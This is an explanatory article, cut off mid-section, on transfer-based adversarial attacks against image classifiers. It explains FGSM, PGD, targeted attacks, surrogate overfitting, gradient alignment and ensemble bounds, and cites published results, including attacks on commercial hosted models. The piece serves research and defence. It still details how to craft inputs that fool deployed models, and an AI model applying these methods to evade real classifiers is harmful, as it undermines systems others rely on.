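# Surrogate-Model Overfitting in Adversarial Attacks and Score Matching as a Remedy

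## What is a transfer attack, and what does it mean to overfit the surrogate?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after someone adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Computing such a pattern normally requires access to the model's parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the change on a model they hold, called the surrogate, and submits the altered input to a different model, the target, whose parameters they have never seen. Sometimes the target gets the input wrong too, but often it does not, because the change exploited some peculiarity of the surrogate. Researchers call this failure overfitting the surrogate.

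### Logits, loss and the input gradient

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a long list of pixel values, and computes one number $z_k(x)$ for each class $k$. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. A loss function measures how badly the probabilities fit the true label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, which is near zero when the true class has a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

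Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters while the images stay fixed, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image. To do this, the attacker uses the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, which has one entry per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation computes the input gradient with about as much computation as it needs for the parameter gradients used in training.

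The added change, called the perturbation $\delta$, must stay within a budget $\varepsilon$. Most work on transfer measures the perturbation with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest absolute change to any pixel value, and requires $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, follows common practice and sets $\varepsilon = 16/255$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, no value may change by more than 16.

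*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such a small change can matter. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have average absolute value $m$. Raising each value by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowering it by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is negative increases the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This increase grows with $n$ even though each value still changes by only $\varepsilon$, and $n$ is about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

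### One step and many steps

That argument leads directly to an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

This is an untargeted attack, since any wrong prediction will do. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class $t$, the target class, so it lowers the loss for $t$ instead of raising the loss for $y$, and the sign flips:

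$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big)$$

In the panda picture $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record.

A single step treats the loss as a straight slope across the whole budget, and for a deep network the slope bends. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

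$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(i)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi$ clips every pixel value to between $x - \varepsilon$ and $x + \varepsilon$, and to the range of valid pixel values. The targeted version again replaces $y$ with $t$ and the plus with a minus. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget. An older variant, the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), starts from the clean image and is otherwise the same. Wang and colleagues use a step size of 1.6/255, with ten steps for an untargeted attack and 300 for a targeted one.

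PGD is good at maximising the surrogate's loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images of handwritten digits and small objects. They found that the runs ended at clearly different perturbations with very similar losses, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher loss. So when a PGD perturbation fails on another model, the cause is rarely weak optimisation on the surrogate.

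### What the attacker can reach

Everything so far assumes white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. Many deployed models offer only query access, where the attacker sends inputs and receives outputs. Wang and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, which use the model's numerical outputs, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. A pure transfer attack uses neither kind of output from the target. The attacker finishes the adversarial example on the surrogate before sending it to the target.

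Even a few queries make the problem far easier, because without them the attacker cannot correct a bad guess. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, took search directions from a surrogate and kept those that worked when tested on the target. Against VGG-16, a widely used image network, their untargeted attack succeeded on 99.9% of images with a median of six queries. Their budget limited the overall length of the perturbation, not the largest pixel change.

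Pure transfer attacks are awkward to defend against, though. An operator can charge for queries, cap them or watch for suspicious runs of them, but none of this helps if the first thing the attacker sends is the finished adversarial example. Keeping the weights secret doesn't help either, because the attacker only needs some model that does a similar task. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a 2018 overview of the field, describes the two usual ways to get one, which are to train a model on the attacker's own data or, where the target accepts queries, to train one to copy the target's outputs. Attackers who train on their own data depend partly on luck. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models and the dataset.

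### Where the idea came from

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced adversarial examples for deep networks, also reported that they transfer. The researchers split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. They then searched for the smallest change to each test image that would make one network misclassify it. A second network, of a different size but trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of the altered images. A network trained on the other half, which shared no training images with the first, misclassified 5.9%, more than the 2.4% for random noise of about the same size.

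Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting to a particular model". Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a much simpler linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. They argued that this agreement would not be expected if adversarial examples came from each network's own erratic overfitting. Instead, they proposed that models trained on the same task learn similar functions, so shifting an input in a direction that fools one model tends to fool the others.

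Attacks on commercial systems followed. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind to label images they had made, trained a surrogate on those labels, and crafted adversarial examples against the surrogate. The hosted model misclassified 84.24% of them. In a follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used only 800 queries and a logistic-regression surrogate to reach misclassification rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. These results showed that an attacker can fool a commercial model with examples crafted against a different model, although the attacks were not pure transfer attacks because the target labelled the surrogate's training data.

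Both studies counted any error as a success. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) also tested targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network predicts a class the attacker chose. It used five networks and 100 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Untargeted perturbations computed on one network left the others correct on only 5% to 39% of the images. Targeted perturbations produced the target class every time on the network used to make them, but only 0% to 4% of the time on any other. The targeted rates were this low even though the perturbations had a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than today's usual cap allows for any single pixel. Targeted examples transferred often only when they were computed on four networks at once, with 11% to 46% reaching the target class on the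 fifth.

Part of the reason is geometric. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region where the model predicts the true class, while a targeted attack has to reach one particular region out of a thousand. Liu and colleagues mapped each network's predictions over a flat slice through the space of images around one photograph and found at most 21 classes in it.

Researchers calculate the transfer rate in slightly different ways. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) take the examples that fool the surrogate and count the share that also fool the target. Wang and colleagues divide by all the examples, including any that failed on the surrogate. The two rates are about the same when the attack nearly always works on the surrogate, as PGD usually does.

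### Overfitting, with the roles changed

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it learns accidents of its training data along with the real pattern, so it does well on that data and badly on new data from the same source. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to transfer attacks. The perturbed image takes the place of the learned parameters, because the optimiser adjusts it. The surrogate takes the place of the training data, and the unseen models take the place of the test data. Success on the surrogate corresponds to training accuracy, and the transfer rate to test accuracy. A perturbation has overfitted if it works on the surrogate through features that the target does not share. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, for example, I-FGSM fooled its surrogate 99.6% of the time but fooled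 one of the other standard models only 7.5% of the time.

Liu and colleagues' maps show an example of how this can happen. In the slice they drew, the region where VGG-16 correctly recognised the photograph contained a small pocket of wrong predictions. None of the other four networks had this pocket. An attacker using VGG-16 as the surrogate could move the image into the pocket and count a success, but every other model would still label the image correctly.

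The analogy also covers underfitting. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) wrote that a one-step attack "underfits" the surrogate because its straight-line approximation fails over larger distances, and that an iterative attack "overfits" because it follows the gradient greedily into "poor local maxima". These maxima are poor only in that other models do not share them. They work very well on the surrogate, which the iterative attack fooled at least 98.6% of the time in the paper's tests.

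The claim about transfer attacks is that the perturbation overfits the surrogate, the network used to compute it. Szegedy and Goodfellow were asking about a different kind of overfitting, whether adversarial examples exist because networks overfit their training images, and they took transfer as evidence against that explanation. Their conclusion and the claim about perturbations can both be right, because a perturbation can exploit weaknesses that many models share as well as quirks unique to the surrogate. The transfer rate depends on the mix of the two.

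The analogy is loose because a training set usually holds thousands of examples drawn from the same source as the test data, whereas a lone surrogate is a single sample and target models don't come from a well-defined population. We should therefore expect overfitting, but its extent is hard to bound. Lin and colleagues adapted standard remedies for ordinary overfitting by combining better optimisers with more models to attack, the counterpart of more training data. Another possibility is to improve the surrogate itself. Score matching does this by fine-tuning the surrogate so that its input gradients follow the data rather than its own quirks.

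A remedy for overfitting has to raise the transfer rate at the same perturbation budget. Success on the surrogate can't show whether a remedy works, because it is already close to 100%. The budget has to stay fixed because larger perturbations transfer better even if the overfitting remains. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the transfer rate between models trained on separate halves of MNIST rose from 5.9% to 43%.

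## What shows that attacks overfit the surrogate?

An overfitted perturbation should nearly always work on the surrogate and nearly always fail on other networks. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found such a gap when they ran ordinary targeted PGD as a baseline in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, which proposes fine-tuning surrogates by score matching. They used 300 steps, a budget of 16/255 and ten target classes. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, produced the target class on ResNet-50 itself 93.77% of the time. On seven other networks, the rate was between 0.60% and 2.76%.

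PGD reached the target class 97.40% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 95.67% of the time on VGG-19 when each network was its own surrogate. Perturbations from ResNet-50 reached it only 2.68% and 1.42% of the time on the same two networks, so the gap is not explained by these networks being harder to fool.

Another possibility is that ResNet-50 has few weaknesses in common with the others, in which case no attack computed on it would transfer. To check this, we can compare PGD with a stronger attack on the same surrogate. Zhu and colleagues also ran the attack that Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, had developed, which randomly resizes the image during the attack and makes a few other changes to PGD. These are the targeted success rates for perturbations computed on ResNet-50:

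| Network tested | Plain PGD | Attack of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 93.77% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 1.42% | 70.77% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 2.76% | 68.03% |
| ResNet-152 | 2.16% | 59.64% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.68% | 57.78% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.60% | 15.50% |
| SqueezeNet | 2.05% | 7.92% |
| ShuffleNet | 1.36% | 6.84% |

So perturbations that fool VGG-19 most of the time existed within the budget, and an attacker could find them using only ResNet-50. PGD found others that worked about as well on ResNet-50 but almost never on VGG-19. This is much better evidence of overfitting than the gap alone. The low rates in the last three rows are harder to interpret, since the stronger attack may also overfit, or those networks may have less in common with ResNet-50.

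The gap is smaller for untargeted attacks. Perturbations from ten steps of PGD on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 61.26% of the time and VGG-19 53.00% of the time. The rate fell to 20.86% on Inception-v3 and to 3.82% on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

### Perturbations of the same image on different surrogates

If a perturbation mostly exploits quirks of its surrogate, then two surrogates should yield unrelated perturbations for the same image. Zhu and colleagues tested this with the Pearson correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two perturbations rise and fall together across the pixels and 0 when they have no linear relation. They compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-152, ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121, and DenseNet-121 with DenseNet-201. For PGD, the correlations were around zero in all three comparisons, even though two of the pairs shared an architecture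 family. Perturbations from surrogates they had fine-tuned correlated more strongly, as expected if fine-tuning removes some of the quirks.

However, attacks can still transfer often when the correlation is near zero. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, in which many tiny changes add up, shows why. Suppose a linear target has $n$ weights of equal size $m$, and each pixel value changes by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. If the perturbation has correlation $\rho$ with the one that would hurt the target most, it moves the output by about $\rho\,\varepsilon m n$. For a colour image with $n \approx 150{,}000$, random signs typically give a correlation of about 0.0026 in size. A correlation of 0.02 would look like zero on most plots, but it would move the output about eight times as far as random noise. Real networks are not linear, but the untargeted rate of 61.26% from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152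 suggests that perturbations with near-zero correlation can still share a useful component.

The comparison also needs a baseline from repeated runs on a single network. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD's random starting points lead to different perturbations even on the same model, so this randomness may account for some of the missing correlation.

### Changing only the random initial weights

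Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, ran a more controlled test. They trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using the same training images and procedure each time. Only the random initial weights differed, which can by itself make trained networks differ. Two networks served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. For each of 100 test images, the researchers computed 100 adversarial examples on each surrogate, matched the attack settings between the two sets, and tried the examples on every target.

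Katzir and Elovici then measured how often a matched pair of examples had the same outcome, and found 80% agreement for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted transfer. They defined targeted transfer as the target choosing the same wrong class as the surrogate. But much of the agreement came from examples that failed whichever surrogate produced them. When the researchers left out the examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted transfer and 14% for targeted transfer. Changing the surrogate's initial weights therefore changed the outcome in 73% and 86% of the remaining cases.

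Those last figures overstate how much the surrogates differ, because leaving out shared failures lowers the agreement on any rare event. If Katzir and Elovici dropped every trial in which both matched examples failed, their percentages would imply average transfer rates of about 17% for untargeted attacks and 12% for targeted ones. At those rates, two surrogates whose successes were unrelated would agree in about 10% and 6% of the remaining trials, respectively. The observed agreement is more than double that, so the surrogates did share some weaknesses, but most of the successes still depended on the surrogate's random starting weights.

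The choice of attack probably added to this fragility. Katzir and Elovici used a version of HopSkipJump, which moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and leaves its examples so close to it that a small shift in the boundary is enough to make them fail. PGD keeps raising the loss after the surrogate misclassifies the input, so its examples may depend less on the exact position of the boundary.

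Two further experiments in the paper each used one surrogate and 100 targets that again differed from it only in their initial weights. On CIFAR-10, the average transfer rate was 36% for untargeted attacks and 23% for targeted attacks. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with a smaller network, the rates were 8% and 2%. Most of the examples failed to transfer even though the surrogates were about as close to the targets as an attacker could expect to get without the targets' parameters.

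Transfer also depends on the image and the target. In the MNIST experiment, untargeted transfer rates had a standard deviation of 0.02 among perturbations of the same image and 0.18 among all perturbations. Evidently, some images are easy to push into an error on many networks, and others on hardly any. When Katzir and Elovici tried MNIST examples on random forests, which are built from decision trees and work very differently from neural networks, the average transfer rate was 74%, compared with 8% for networks of the same design as the surrogate. A high transfer rate can therefore mean that the target is easy to fool, rather than that the perturbation avoids relying on features peculiar to the surrogate.

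### Do more steps mean more overfitting?

An attack might overfit the surrogate by taking too many steps, just as a model can overfit by training for too long. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones. They concluded that single-step attacks were best against a model whose parameters the attacker does not know.

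Dong and colleagues ran I-FGSM on Inception-v3 with between one and ten steps and found that the attack's success on other networks gradually fell as the number of steps grew. A single step fooled Inception-v3 72.3% of the time and three other standard networks 25.3% to 28.2% of the time. With ten steps, the rate on Inception-v3 rose to 100%, while the rates on the other three fell to between 16.2% and 22.8%. When the researchers used each of four standard networks as the surrogate, ten steps transferred better than one in only two of the twelve surrogate-target pairs.

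Part of the fall may have nothing to do with overfitting. Dong and colleagues set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, a single step moves a pixel value by 16, while each of ten steps moves it by 1.6. A value that goes up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 from where it started. Ten-step perturbations can therefore be smaller overall under the same budget, and smaller perturbations transfer less well. Dong and colleagues' remedy was momentum, which adds up past gradients so that the direction changes less from step to step. Momentum kept the transfer rate high as the number of steps grew. They thought it helped the attack escape from regions peculiar to the surrogate, but noted that it also makes perturbations larger overall, which might improve transfer by itself.

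Zhao and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about targeted attacks. They found that untargeted attacks converge quickly but that targeted ones need many more steps to reach their best transfer rate. Earlier researchers had usually stopped after 20 steps or fewer and found that targeted attacks hardly transferred. One team described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, for example, used ten steps on single models and got hit rates close to zero on other models. In one case reported in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), the targeted transfer rate of Zhao and colleagues' attack rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300.

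Both findings can hold because the attacks differ in more than their number of steps. Zhao and colleagues randomly resize and pad the image during the attack, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of the input. When they tested each part of the attack separately, resizing and padding produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum and gradient smoothing made little difference. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the negative logit of the target class, $-z_t$. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to $z_t$ is $p_t - 1$, where $p_t$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class, so it approaches zero as $p_t$ approaches 1. The derivative of $-z_t$ is always $-1$, so the attack can keep raising $z_t$ long after the surrogate classifies the image as the target.

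Running more steps helps little without these changes. The plain PGD attack in the table above also ran for 300 steps, but it reached the target class on other networks less than 3% of the time.

The comparison with training suggests why. Long training risks overfitting when the examples are few and fixed, but it often keeps helping when they are varied. A targeted attack has to build up evidence for one class, so 20 steps probably leave it underfitted. Random resizing varies the input, so later steps are more likely to strengthen features that other networks also use. A plain untargeted attack on one network needs only a few steps to cause an error, and further steps can raise the loss by exploiting features specific to that network.

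If this explanation is right, extra steps should also help an untargeted attack that uses several surrogates, and they did in Dong and colleagues' experiments. They attacked three of their four standard networks at once and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the fourth. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled the held-out network more often than a single step did, whichever network was held out. With Inception-v3 held out, the success rate rose from 45.7% with one step to 72.1% with ten. Ten steps on any one of the same three surrogates fooled Inception-v3 at most 37.8% of the time.

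*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) compared seven iterative attacks and likewise found that the best number of steps depends on the attack. All except plain I-FGSM improved at first with more steps, and VMI-FGSM, which adjusts each gradient using gradients at nearby points, improved throughout the range tested. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of overfitting. A better sign is a success rate that rises on the surrogate but falls on other models, provided the perturbations stay the same size.

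### Overfitting as a sampling problem

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turn the analogy with learning into mathematics. They treat a model's parameters $\theta$ as a random draw from a distribution. An attacker holds $N$ such models and wants an input $x'$ with a high loss on models they have not seen. The average loss over the whole distribution and the average over the attacker's surrogates are

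$$L_P(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\big], \qquad L_E(x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_{\theta_i}(x'), y)$$

Let $x^*$ be the input within the budget with the highest $L_P$, so no other transfers better on average. Yao and colleagues define the transferability error of $x'$ as the shortfall $L_P(x^*) - L_P(x')$. The table of attacks on ResNet-50 suggested such a shortfall for PGD, whose perturbation transferred far less well than others within the budget.

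The attacker can't compute $L_P$ and maximises $L_E$ instead. To see what this costs, split the error into three parts:

$$L_P(x^*) - L_P(x') = \big[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)\big] + \big[L_E(x^*) - L_E(x')\big] + \big[L_E(x') - L_P(x')\big]$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $x'$ has the highest surrogate loss within the budget. The error is therefore at most twice the largest difference between $L_P$ and $L_E$ at any allowed input. If the surrogates' average loss is close to the population's everywhere within the budget, overfitting cannot weaken the attack much.

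Yao and colleagues then bound that difference. With probability at least $1 - \eta$,

$$\text{transferability error} \;\le\; 4R_N + \beta\sqrt{\frac{18\,b}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/b}\,H^{1/a}}{\eta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the largest possible loss, $a$ is any constant above 1, and $b = a/(a-1)$. The term $R_N$ measures how easily an input can be tailored to particular surrogates. To compute it, label each surrogate plus or minus at random and find the input that best raises the loss on the plus models while lowering it on the minus models. If some input can do this well for almost any labelling, $R_N$ is large. The term $H$ measures how strongly the surrogates depend on one another, and it is smallest when they are independent.

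For standard fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that $R_N$ is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$. If the level of dependence stays fixed, halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many surrogates. Adding near-copies of existing surrogates helps less because it increases $H$.

Experiments by Yao and colleagues support the advice to use more surrogates more strongly than the advice to vary them. They trained 54 small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked up to 18 of them at once, and tested the results on a separate ResNet-18. Adding networks raised the success rate on all three datasets. For a squared-error loss, $L_P$ is the error of the models' average prediction plus the variance of their predictions, so disagreement among models should also help the attacker. But when they measured the variance during their attacks, it was only about a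 tenth of the loss and contributed little.

The main assumption is that the target comes from the same distribution as the surrogates. Katzir and Elovici's experiments come close to meeting it, since their networks differed only in their random initial weights. Their low transfer rates show that a single surrogate can be a poor guide even to networks this similar. Attackers rarely know the target's architecture and training data well enough to build surrogates that match it so closely.

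Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, assume instead that targets lie in a neighbourhood of the surrogate. They define the distance between two models as the difference in their average loss on ordinary data, so any two accurate classifiers count as close. This does not solve the problem, because two networks with equal average loss are at distance zero even if no perturbation transfers between them.

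Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, drop the assumption of a shared distribution. They point out that a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision-transformer target differ in architecture and training even if both learned from the same dataset. Their risk $R$ is an average loss for the attacker, between 0 and 1, that is low when the attack succeeds. Write $R_S$ for the risk over the population of surrogates, $R_T$ for the risk over the population of targets, and $\hat R_S$ for the average over the $K$ surrogates the attacker actually has. In its simplest form, their result is that, with high probability,

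$$R_T(x') \;\le\; \max_{\|u\|_2 \le \rho} \hat R_S(x' + u) \;+\; \varepsilon_K \;+\; D$$

The first term is the worst result on the surrogates when the adversarial example itself moves by up to $\rho$. It is low when the attack succeeds and the loss is flat in input space, and Zheng and colleagues build an attack algorithm around this term. The second term, $\varepsilon_K$, accounts for having only a sample of surrogates. It shrinks as $K$ grows, but its formula divides by $K - 1$, so the bound gives no guarantee for an attack on a single surrogate, where overfitting is worst.

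The last term, $D$, is the largest difference between $R_T$ and $R_S$ among examples that work well on the surrogate population. An attacker would need access to the targets to calculate it, so Zheng and colleagues use $D$ only as a guide to choosing varied surrogates. More surrogates of the same kind reduce $\varepsilon_K$ but do not change $D$, so an attacker with a hundred ResNets may still know little about what will fool a vision transformer.

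## What makes a perturbation carry over from one model to another?

A perturbation transfers when it raises the target's loss as well as the surrogate's. For small perturbations, whether this happens depends on the two models' input gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out the relation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and tested it on a range of classifiers.

### Gradient alignment and gradient size

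Write $\hat g$ for the surrogate's input gradient at the clean image, $g$ for the target's, and $\ell$ for the target's loss on the true label. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the target's loss by about the inner product of $\delta$ and $g$:

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \approx \delta^\top g$$

The attacker can't see $g$, so they choose the $\delta$ that works best on the surrogate. If the budget limits the perturbation's length, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, the best choice is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $\hat g$. The target's loss then rises by about

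$$\delta^\top g = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target's parameters would step along $g$ itself and gain $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. So $\cos\theta$, the gradient alignment, is the fraction of the white-box gain that the transfer attack keeps. At zero the perturbation does nothing to the target, and below zero it makes the target more confident in the right answer. If the budget instead caps the change to each pixel, the attack steps along $\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$ and the fraction becomes $\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)^\top g / \|g\|_1$.

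The formula no longer includes the length of the surrogate's gradient, but it still includes the length of the target's. A target should therefore be easier to fool from any surrogate if its loss is steep relative to how far the loss has to rise. Gradient length alone is not a reliable guide to vulnerability, because multiplying a linear classifier's outputs by ten makes its gradient ten times as long without changing any prediction. Demontis and colleagues therefore compare gradient sizes only between models trained with the same algorithm. In their tests, the classifier with the longest gradients was not the most vulnerable.

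The researchers trained simpler and more complex versions of six kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, small neural networks and random forests, to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data. Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients produced more similar perturbations, and transfer attacks between them came closer to doing as much damage as white-box attacks. Both correlations were statistically significant. The main findings also held for Android malware detection, where the attacker disguised malicious apps by adding up to 30 features.

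Simpler models were harder to fool as targets because their gradients were smaller. They also made better surrogates. To explain this, Demontis and colleagues measured how much a surrogate's loss at a given point varied when they retrained it on a new sample of data. The loss of complex surrogates varied more, and attacks crafted on them transferred less well. An attack may overfit such a surrogate by climbing a peak in the loss that exists only because of the particular data the surrogate was trained on.

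The formula applies only to targets with a gradient, which random forests lack, but forests were still easy to fool in the digit experiments. In one tree, a branch tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the attack changed the tree's output by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A perturbation that alters nearly every pixel will cross a few such thresholds whichever surrogate produced it. This probably also explains why Katzir and Elovici's examples fooled random forests much more often than networks of the same design as the surrogate. In the malware test, the attack changed only a few features, and forests were much more robust.

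### What happens when researchers set the alignment themselves?

A correlation doesn't show that alignment causes transfer. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, tested this by training pairs of small networks on MNIST with a penalty that controlled the angle between their gradients. They then ran an iterative attack with an unusually large budget and measured transfer in both directions:

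| Gradients trained to be | First network to second | Second network to first |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 26.8% | 31.1% |
| Parallel | 72.0% | 74.1% |
| Perpendicular | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Opposite | 43.5% | 48.7% |

The average alignment was 0.209 without the penalty and 0.002 for perpendicular gradients. The first three rows fit the first-order account fairly well, although perpendicular gradients should have stopped transfer altogether. The last row contradicts the account, because with an alignment of about −0.9, a perturbation that hurts one network should help the other, but transfer was more common than without the penalty. Adam and colleagues suggest that the attack moved so far that it passed over a peak in the other network's confidence and came down on the far side. The formula uses gradients at the clean image, so it is only reliable over distances where those gradients hardly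 change.

Adversarial examples often transfer better from one model to another than in reverse, even though the alignment between the two models is the same in both directions. Adam and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to gradient length, and they tested the explanation by training networks with gradients of different lengths. Examples computed on a network with gradients of length 0.1 fooled a network with gradients of length 7 in 76.8% of cases, compared with 14.3% in the other direction.

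The intermediate cases suggest that this happens more because steep networks are poor surrogates than because they are easy targets. The researchers kept one network at 0.1 and raised the other from 0.5 to 7. The transfer rate from the 0.1 network to the steeper one slipped from 82.4% to 76.8%. In the other direction, the rate fell from 82.3% to 14.3%, even though the target was always the 0.1 network. That larger drop is in line with what Demontis and colleagues found for complex surrogates.

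### A shared part and a private part

A small example shows how overfitting the surrogate lowers alignment. Suppose every model's gradient is the sum of a shared part $s$, the same for all models, and a private part $p_i$, which belongs to model $i$ alone:

$$g_i = s + p_i, \qquad \|s\| = 1, \quad \|p_i\| = 3$$

Let all these parts be perpendicular to one another. Each gradient then has length $\sqrt{1 + 9} = \sqrt{10}$. The inner product of two models' gradients is 1, because only the shared part contributes, so their alignment is $1/10 = 0.10$.

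A step of length $\varepsilon$ along one model's gradient raises that model's own loss by $\sqrt{10}\,\varepsilon$, or about $3.16\,\varepsilon$. It raises any other model's loss by only $0.32\,\varepsilon$, because most of the step lies along the private part of the gradient, which has no effect on other models. If a model misclassifies the image once its loss has risen by $0.5\,\varepsilon$, the attack succeeds easily on the surrogate and fails on every other model.

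Now suppose the attacker averages the gradients of $N$ surrogates. The shared part stays at length 1, while the private parts point in different directions and shrink to a combined length of $3/\sqrt{N}$. The alignment with a new model is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{1 + 9/N}}$$

With nine surrogates, the alignment is 0.22, and the target model's loss rises by $0.71\,\varepsilon$, enough to fool it. With unlimited surrogates, the alignment approaches $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. It can't go higher because the target's gradient has a component that no surrogate shares.

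The other option is to shrink the private part of a single surrogate. Cutting its length from 3 to 1 gives an alignment of $1/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{10}) = 0.22$, the same as averaging nine models. In general, dividing the private part by $k$ raises alignment as much as averaging $k^2$ surrogates. Any remedy for overfitting has to either average surrogates or shrink the private part, and fine-tuning by score matching is meant to do the second.

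The numbers in the example are fairly realistic. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured an average alignment of 0.141 between ResNet-18 and VGG-16, both trained on CIFAR-10. In the example's terms, the private part would be about 2.5 times as long as the shared part. The highest possible alignment is the square root of the alignment between the two models, which is about 0.38 here.

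However, the private parts of real models are unlikely to be perpendicular, because models of one family probably share some quirks. Suppose that, of the 9 units of squared private length, 5 belong to a part that all ResNets share and 4 to the individual network. Averaging ResNets removes only the individual part, so even with unlimited ResNets, the alignment with a vision transformer rises only from 0.10 to 0.13. This is why adding more surrogates of the same kind did not change the last term in Zheng and colleagues' bound.

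### Smoothness and similarity

The first-order account says nothing about how quickly the gradients change along the way. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, included this in a bound on the probability of transfer. They call a model $\beta$-smooth if, for any two inputs and any label,

$$\|\nabla_x \ell(x_1, y) - \nabla_x \ell(x_2, y)\|_2 \le \beta\,\|x_1 - x_2\|_2$$

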